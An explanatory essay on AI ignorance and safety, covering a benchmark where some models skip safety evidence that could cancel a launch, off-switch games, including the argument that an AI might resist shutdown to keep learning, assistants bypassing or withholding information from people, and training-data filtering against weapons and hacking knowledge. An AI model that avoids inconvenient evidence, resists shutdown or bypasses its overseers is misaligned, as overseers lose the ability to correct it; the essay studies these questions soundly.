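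An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. An agent that had no reason to look should open the report when the stakes rise. An agent that was avoiding the consequences of knowing should open it when those consequences are removed. An agent that overlooked the report may open it once someone points it out.

### People who would rather not know

The best-known human experiment is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One person chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger who had no say. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* summarises the results. When people knew that the choice was between $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger and $5 each, 26 per cent took the $6. In another version, people saw only their own payments but could look at the stranger's for free. Only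 56 per cent looked, and 63 per cent of people took the $6.

If everyone who chose generously had cared only about the stranger's payment, they would all have looked. Many people seem to want to avoid being knowingly selfish, and not knowing gives them what Dana and colleagues call moral wiggle room. Their ignorance let them make a profitable choice without a guilty conscience. It did not work by changing what someone else would do, as it can in bargaining, because the stranger could not punish them.

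Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version, which makes it harder to explain as an effort to impress the experimenters. In a later study, *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of people avoided the information, and selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points when people did not know their partner's politics. Conscience may not be the only reason people avoid information. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tested other explanations and found support for more than one motive.

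### The SAFE benchmark

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) examines whether AI models avoid awkward facts in a similar way. In its SAFE benchmark, a model plays a professional deciding whether to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with a new tool for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately without it. Inspection reveals a problem, and the model then chooses whether to halt, launch anyway or launch with a partial fix.

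Tafveez built 900 scenarios by combining:

- five fields: healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery
- three probabilities that the evidence will reveal a problem: 10, 40 or 70 per cent
- four levels of severity, from a documentation error with no effect to systematic bias against a protected group
- five costs of looking: 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a mandatory review that might cancel the project
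- three forms of evidence: a report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a pile of background material.

Four models went through every scenario five times. The table shows the share of runs in which they inspected a report that was directly offered.

| Model | All severities and probabilities | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
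| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity had the largest effect on how much the models inspected. They inspected less as the price rose, although Opus hardly changed. The form of the evidence made little difference overall. Probability had only a weak effect, which Tafveez finds striking because the models nearly always explained their choices by weighing costs against benefits.

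The small rise in inspection rates is less surprising given what a report is worth. The scenarios do not specify how often a problem leads to a failed launch. Suppose the two more serious kinds always do and the two milder kinds never do. A report that might reveal a serious problem then saves 150 points whenever there is one, so it is worth 15 points at a probability of 10 per cent and 105 points at 70 per cent. An agent that maximised its points would give up 10 points for it at the lower probability, but not 30 or 60, and would give up any of these amounts at the higher one. A report about a mild problem is worth nothing at any probability. Averaged over all the scenarios, this agent's inspection rate would rise by only about 20 to 25 percentage points, not far above the 13 to 21 percentage points for the three models whose rates had room to rise.

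By the same reasoning, o3 often had good reason to skip a report about a negligible problem. Opus inspected in 85 per cent of those cases, so it must have paid for many reports that could hardly have changed a sensible decision. It seems to have inspected more out of habitual caution than because it had calculated what the information was worth.

Inspecting and acting on the findings were also separate tendencies. Opus inspected most often, but once it had inspected, it halted the launch least often, in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for Sonnet and 71 per cent for o3. All four models usually responded sensibly to serious findings, and Opus and Sonnet halted every time a finding required it. But when the models chose a partial fix, all except Sonnet were usually vague about what it would be.

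### The price of looking and the duties of knowing

A model that rarely inspects may be saving points or avoiding an awkward discovery. To distinguish these, Tafveez ran another test on 50 scenarios, which varied the points deducted for inspecting separately from the consequences of finding a problem. In some versions, finding a problem had no automatic consequence. In others, the model had to fix any problem before launch, and the text sometimes added that this could delay or cancel the project.

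| Model | Free, no duty to fix | 60 points, no duty to fix | Free, duty to fix, may delay or cancel the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When looking was free, a duty to fix problems did not put off GPT-5.5 or Opus, and it put off Sonnet only slightly. The duty should have deterred them if they behaved like the people who left the stranger's payment hidden. When looking cost 60 points, the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 to 47 per cent with the duty alone, and to 55 per cent when the text also mentioned cancellation. Tafveez suggests that talk of obligations may make an inspection seem like a required step. This could also explain why most models inspected almost every time in the main benchmark when asking for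 a report triggered a mandatory review.

The exception is o3. When it had a duty to fix problems and evidence was free, it inspected the evidence 86 per cent of the time if the text did not mention cancellation, but only 40 per cent if it did. Tafveez attributes the drop to the threat to the payoff, not to the duty, and counts this as evidence against strategic ignorance. But avoiding a fact because knowing it could get the project cancelled is strategic ignorance in the sense that matters for bargaining or insurance.

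Skipping the evidence can also earn the most points. Suppose a minor flaw makes a launch fail one time in ten. Launching with the flaw is worth 75 points on average, and cancelling is worth nothing. If finding the flaw would force a cancellation, and there is a 40 per cent chance of finding one, a free look lowers the average score by 30 points. Tafveez also removed the duty to fix problems from cases where o3 had skipped the evidence, and o3 then chose to inspect in 64 per cent of them. The same change made no difference in any of GPT-5.5's 23 cases and changed the choice in only 8 per cent of Sonnet's.

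None of the models' explanations for skipping evidence described ignorance as an advantage, although the AI system that classified the explanations checked for this first. This is weak evidence about the models' motives, because the explanations left out things that clearly mattered. In selected cases where a model had skipped vague background material, presenting the evidence as a report changed the decision 48 to 80 per cent of the time, but only 20 to 68 per cent of the new explanations mentioned the change. The price and duty tests are more informative because they measure what the models do.

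The benchmark is still easier for models than real work. In each scenario, the model learns where there is, or might be, evidence about safety and only has to say whether it wants to look. An agent at work first has to notice that something is worth looking at.

### Agents that overlook the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested whether AI agents notice useful things they weren't looking for. In three standard tests of AI agents, they planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In two of the tests, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

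| Test | Runs in which the agent saw that the solution existed | Runs in which it tried to open or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A with extra training. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the command in 97.5 per cent of runs and used it in 0.5 per cent. It completed 43 per cent of the tasks, so using the command would have helped it a great deal. Obvious file names did not help much either. In one SWE-Bench trial, the researchers named the file SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST, and the agent opened it in 7 per cent of runs.

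An agent might leave such a file alone for a good reason, such as suspecting a trap or thinking that using the answer would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another AI model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after seeing a solution they did not use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 5 per cent of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. In more than 96 per cent of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. Written reasoning can leave things out, as the SAFE results show, but the agents' behaviour also suggests that they overlooked the solution. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, it did so 95 per cent of the time. When they only asked it, just after the file had appeared, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it did so 53 per cent of the time on Terminal-Bench, up from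 37 per cent.

These agents mostly failed to look at something they had good reason to examine. The instrumental convergence argument is about agents that recognise what would help them, so it does not predict what a less attentive agent will do. In some tests, agents used the solution more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest, but on AppWorld its rate stayed near zero at every setting. None of the three models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and more capable agents may overlook less.

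Giving agents a tool for editing files made them better at fixing bugs but less likely to open the solution. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn this narrow focus from training examples in which the agent expected every result. Such examples teach an agent to fetch what its plan requires, but never to change the plan in response to what it finds. The researchers tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task. None made the agents more likely to use the solution.

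## The off switch: whether an assistant that knows less defers more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an AI unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since their decision can show whether they approve of its plans. If this is right, some ignorance makes an AI safer, because the less it knows about people's wishes, the more it gains by waiting for their decision.

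### Letting the human decide

In the game, an AI is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling a human what it plans to do and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, such as disabling the off switch. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

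Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −40 to 60, and not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice will approve 60 per cent of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking adds 8 because Alice says no in the other 40 per cent of cases and avoids an average loss of 20.

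Now suppose the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls to 0.5. If the assistant were certain that Alice wanted the hotel, it would gain nothing by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to Good's theorem, since the assistant learns from Alice's answer whether the booking is a good idea. If interrupting Alice lowered the payoff by 1, the first assistant would still ask, but the more confident one would book without asking.

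### Humans who make mistakes

Alice might give the wrong answer because she misjudges what she wants, or the assistant might mishear her. If the probability of such an error is *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε* to the confident assistant, so it stops asking once *ε* is above about 1.2 per cent, as Neth points out. Asking is worth 18 − 26*ε* to the less confident assistant, which keeps asking until *ε* reaches about 31 per cent, so the assistant that knows less about Alice's wishes tolerates a much higher error rate.

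Good's theorem still holds in this example, as long as the assistant is free to ignore Alice's answer. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, the confident assistant would book the hotel even after Alice said no, because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average. Deferring means giving up that freedom, so an AI can want to hear what people think and still refuse to give them the final say.

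Sometimes a robot would be right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that estimates what the person wants can do better than one that always obeys. But this depends on how the robot represents people's preferences. If the robot leaves out something they care about, it obeys less than it should and might do better to always obey.

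Some uncertainty is therefore needed if people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an AI that estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. But designers can't just make an AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what people want cannot pick a useful action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the AI was most useful when exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

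### Once the AI has learned enough

In the original game, the AI can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other ways to learn this might disable the switch, use them and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

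Suppose people have one of two goals, and an AI thinks each is equally likely. If the AI pursues a compromise, the result is worth 30. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves, which is worth 60. If the AI pursues a single goal, the result is worth 100 if the goal is right and nothing if it is wrong. An AI that can only compromise or shut down will shut down. But it might also be able to avoid shutdown, study people for a while and then pursue whichever goal seems right. This plan is best if the AI expects to have more than a 60 per cent chance of identifying the right goal. So an AI that is still unsure has a reason to resist shutdown now if it expects to learn enough later.

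Preventing the AI from learning would not solve this problem. It defers only because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and if so, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thought their behaviour was unrelated to the right goal, it would have no reason to defer to them.

One reply is that an AI in this position should resist being shut down. If it has learned what people want, and can achieve 100 where they would achieve 60, shutting it down would be a mistake by their own standards. An AI with a long future would also have good reason to keep learning before doing anything irreversible. On this view, the danger comes only from an AI that learns the wrong goal, perhaps because its initial assumptions ruled out the right one.

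Critics answer that people want an off switch because they might get those assumptions wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. Such an AI might ask about the colour, but it is certain about the paperclips, so an objection to them would not make it doubt its plan. Arbital adds that the AI would resist correction of its assumptions for the same reason it would resist a change to a fixed goal.

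The two sides mostly agree about what the AI would do, but they disagree about whether developers can choose initial assumptions that lead it to the right goal. Neth doubts they can, since choosing those assumptions is presumably as hard as writing down the right goal, a task the off-switch game was meant to avoid. A more modest defence is that uncertainty may still be useful while AI systems have a lot left to learn about people.

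Even a very simple robot can be impossible to correct if it starts out too confident. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. If the person wants the first shape, the next block has to go on the side. If they want the second, it can go on the side or on top. The robot assumes the person is just building efficiently, so it considers a block on the side twice as likely if they want the first shape. If the robot was 30 per cent confident in the first shape, a block on the side raises its confidence to only 46 per cent, and it finishes the second. A block on top would only make it more confident that the person wanted the second shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, the person cannot get the first.

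Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block on the side must mean they want the first. The robot's initial beliefs stay the same, but the person can now correct them with a single move.

### When each side knows something

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. In practice, a coding assistant may have read files that its user has never opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each side may know something the other doesn't. The human and the AI still want exactly the same thing, and the human is perfectly rational.

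In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code for the job, written for either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code at once, ask her whether to run it, or drop the plan, which is worth 0. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them.

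| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 can't tell whether the code would gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. A person with version 2.0 would either gain 5 or lose 1, so she agrees. The average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. When the assistant asks about modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which gains 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. People with version 1.0 benefit from legacy code that they would have refused if asked, because they could not have told it from the modern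 code that crashes their computers. However, one time in four, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed person would have stopped.

If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, it could always ask. She would then approve only the code that suited her computer, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues prove two general results about who should decide:

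- If the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without lowering the payoff. This covers the original off-switch game, and it holds even if the human is missing some of the facts.
- If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, does not always make the AI defer more, although the results above suggest that it should.

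### A better-informed person and an AI that asks less

Suppose there are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The person knows something about the version, and the assistant knows the type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, either type of code loses on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, both types gain 3, so she agrees. The assistant does best by asking about both types, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

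Now suppose she can see the full version number. On version 1.0 she still refuses. On version 1.1 she agrees, because she doesn't know the type and a gain of 3 outweighs a loss of 2. If the assistant keeps asking about everything, the average payoff rises to 7/6.

But asking about type A is now counterproductive. Before, asking prevented the loss of 2 on version 1.1, but also the gain of 1 on version 1.0. Now she approves the code on version 1.1 anyway, so asking only prevents the gain. The assistant should therefore run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. If she also learned the type of code, the assistant could go back to asking every time.

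| What the person knows | What the assistant asks about | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the version | Both types | 1.00 |
| Full version | Type B only | 1.33 |
| Full version and type of code | Both types | 1.67 |

New information lets the pair run the code in combinations of cases they could not single out before. The best new combination may require the assistant to ask more or to ask less. In the table, the payoff rises at every step, while the amount of asking falls and then rises.

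### A less-informed AI that asks less

Keeping an AI ignorant can also make it defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and knows which she is. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
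|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart fixes the code without asking if there are many bugs, since both kinds of programmer benefit. Otherwise it asks, and novices accept the fix while experts refuse it. It gets every case right, for an average payoff of 11/6.

Suppose instead that the assistant can only tell whether there are few bugs or more than a few. If there are more than a few, an expert gains 2 from a fix when there are many bugs and loses 1 when there are some. Fixing the code is worthwhile on average, so the assistant does it without asking. It asks only when there are few bugs, which is a third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls to 10/6.

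If the assistant knew nothing at all about the bugs, it would ask every time.

| What the assistant knows | When it asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bugs | Always | 1.50 |
| Whether there are more than a few | One time in three | 1.67 |
| Whether there are few, some or many | Two times in three | 1.83 |
| The number of bugs and the programmer's skill | It never needs to | 1.83 |

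In both examples, better information never lowers the payoff. This is true whenever the players want the same thing and play the best joint strategy. But people who want an AI to defer cannot judge by the payoff, because deference may rise or fall as the payoff rises.

The comparison also requires one situation to be a noisier version of the other. Suppose an action gains 2 if two coins landed differently and loses 1 if they match. If the human and the AI each see one coin, they can get at most 0.75 on average. If the human hears only whether the coins match, and the AI sees nothing, they get 1 on average. Together they know less than before, but the human now knows the one fact that matters and can use it.

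Letting the AI send messages does not reliably make it defer more. An AI that can report everything it has seen can always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that slightly expanding the set of messages an AI can send can make it defer less if the set is still too small for a full report.

### People who read nothing into a question

In these examples, the person can infer something about the code from the fact that the assistant asked. Real people may not think this far, so Garber and colleagues also consider a person who judges each request as if the assistant asked about everything. The surprising effects on deference remain, and giving the person more information can now lower the payoff as well.

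Suppose type A code gains 4, 1 and 1 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, while type B loses 3 on the first two and gains 3 on the last. The assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B. A person who sees only the first digit of the version number refuses if it is a 1, since the four possible results add up to −1, and agrees if it is a 2. The average payoff is (4 + 1 + 1 + 3)/6 = 1.5.

If she sees that she has version 1.0, she compares a gain of 4 with a loss of 3 and agrees. But the assistant asks only about type B, so she always takes the loss, and the average payoff falls to 1. An assistant acting in her interest would have a reason to hide the full version number from her.

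### Relaxing the assumptions

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share all payoffs, that they interact only once, that asking is free and that the human is rational. Both sides also have to find the best joint strategy, which can be very hard to compute. The examples show that such cases are possible, but not how often they arise in practice.

An AI that bypasses people only when this gives them a higher payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff it maximises may leave out some of what they care about. If the person with version 2.0 also cared about having a say in what runs on her computer, the 7/4 would overstate how well the assistant had served her.

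In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, and only the robot can tell which. The human operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a broken bracket, so she expects the plan to gain 49 on average and would approve it if asked. The bracket is in fact broken, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her mind, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

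If both took a question to mean the bracket was broken, the operator would stop the robot and they would lose only the 100. Tong finds that repetition can help them reach this understanding. After a few accidents, the operator's estimate of the danger will pass 34 per cent, and she will start to intervene when asked. She may also learn from the robot's earlier questions that it asks only when something is wrong.

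Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, also study repeated decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They prove that under certain conditions on the two players' incentives, the AI cannot gain by acting more independently if doing so harms the human. They also trained two language models to play the two roles in tasks such as managing access to a smart lock, and the models learned to commit fewer safety violations. Because a model played the human, the experiment is limited evidence about how real supervisors would behave. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the original game to several AI agents and finds that uncertainty can still make them defer in particular cases.

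When payoffs are not shared, better information can hurt the person the AI is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI helps a defender against an attacker. The AI learns what type of defender it is helping and can announce this publicly before the attacker moves. On average, the defender would do better without the AI because of how the attacker responds, as with the opponent in the card game. The AI would avoid this loss if it could commit in advance to revealing nothing, but otherwise it will want to speak once it knows the defender's type.

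Developers could also reward deference directly, so that it no longer depends on what the AI knows. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the AI separate goals in strict order of priority, with waiting for the human first and the task last. He proves that such an AI will always wait in a one-round game like Garber and colleagues', whatever each side knows, and gives a weaker guarantee for longer tasks and imperfectly learned goals.

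This gives up the original hope that deference would follow from wanting the best for people. In the file deletion game, an assistant that always waits and cannot describe the code gets 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi also shows that an AI can defer fully and still do harm on average. His proof that people will benefit assumes that they switch the AI off whenever their information makes that the better choice.

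## Keeping knowledge out of AI models on purpose

A clerk who doesn't know the code to a safe can't be tricked into revealing it. Developers can similarly keep knowledge of dangerous subjects out of an AI model so that it is unable to help with them, whatever its goals. This differs from the off-switch game, where uncertainty about people's wishes gave an AI a reason to wait.

Developers have three main ways to make a model uninformed by design:

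- Filtering removes text on a subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, but that does not bring out knowledge the model never had.
- Unlearning trains a finished model to lose or scramble what it knows about a subject. It lets a developer deal with a danger discovered late, without training a new model from scratch.
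- Restricted access limits what a deployed system can see, such as websites, databases or a user's private data. It can stop a system from leaking secrets, finding the answers to a test or fetching dangerous facts for a stranger. It works only while the developer controls the system.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons, and used harmless but related biology as a stand-in. An AI model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and a program flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the data. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per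 cent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz about weapons-related biology. Since a model can score 46 per cent on it just by picking the longest answer, the researchers dropped the questions that were easy to guess and added a version that does not list the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading and common sense.

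The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

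Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could presumably do the same with the text it finds. Circuit breaking prevented models from using facts in the prompt this way, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

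O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search tool could find the facts without the model. They also see a use for this weakness in models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company could let the model consult a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The attack on the filtered models was large by the standards of earlier research, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone who already had the right text could repeat it for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text is the harder part to get, since WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack the expertise to collect the missing material, who are also the people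 a knowledgeable model would help most.

Where the missing data is easy to get, filtering offers much less protection. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to fill in gaps in protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns to predict words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much for other proteins. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance on viral proteins for $80 or less.

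Most of the loss from filtering was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one.

Models can learn a surprising amount from stray fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth.

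Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) combined filtering with something like unlearning during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters.

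| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the attack was about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with three times for the smallest model tested. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's training text. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical quiz questions.

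These methods all require a description of what to remove, but it is hard to list every kind of harmful text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead specifies what a model should keep and makes it forget everything else.

### Removable knowledge

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from everyone, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. A developer could train separate models for different users, but this is expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a single model. Dangerous text changes only that part, and the model trains on other text with that part switched off. After training, the developer sets that part's parameters to zero to remove the knowledge.

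*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, covering subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. Five versions of the model took about a fifth as much training as five filtered models would.

Knowledge that a model already has is harder to confine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move it into removable parts of a finished model. Cutting out those parts still left 30 to 37 points of the model's WMDP-Bio score in the rest of the network, and removing the remainder took a further clean-up step.

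### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
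| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This is most likely because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill. Exploiting a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as finding and fixing it, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. The biology in WMDP-Bio is different because it consists largely of specific facts that appear in a small share of documents.

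Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it could have inherited whatever K3 had learned about attacks, but that can't explain much of the score because K3 solved only a third of the tasks.

Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's score to below it. A model's ability matters more when it won't refuse requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with hacking without objection when British and American government institutes tested it.

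### Withholding knowledge of people

Some researchers propose keeping an AI ignorant of the people who supervise it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. But if it also knows what people tend to approve of, the design may only look good. They compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

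Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve all of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. About 91 per cent of the approved designs are then good. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, and 90 per cent of its bad designs are approved, only about 53 per cent of the approved designs are good. The AI's knowledge of the reviewers makes the review much less useful to them.

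Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the AI. A system that understands people well needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. If a bug made an AI pursue the opposite of its goal, the result would be worse for a goal based on human values than for one based on solving puzzles. An AI that cares about what people actually value would also give its enemies something to threaten.

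Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. Instructions for designing a transit system reveal something about people because the system is for them, and puzzles that people have written also reveal something about them. It is also unclear how to give an AI a useful task without a model of what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

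Today's chatbots learn from so much human text that a developer could at most withhold selected facts about how people supervise them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suggest detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning as one candidate, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching.

### Text about misaligned AI

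Training data also contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) worried that models might learn from this material how an AI is expected to behave. He wanted researchers to measure the effect and test remedies, but he did not want people to stop sharing pessimistic views.

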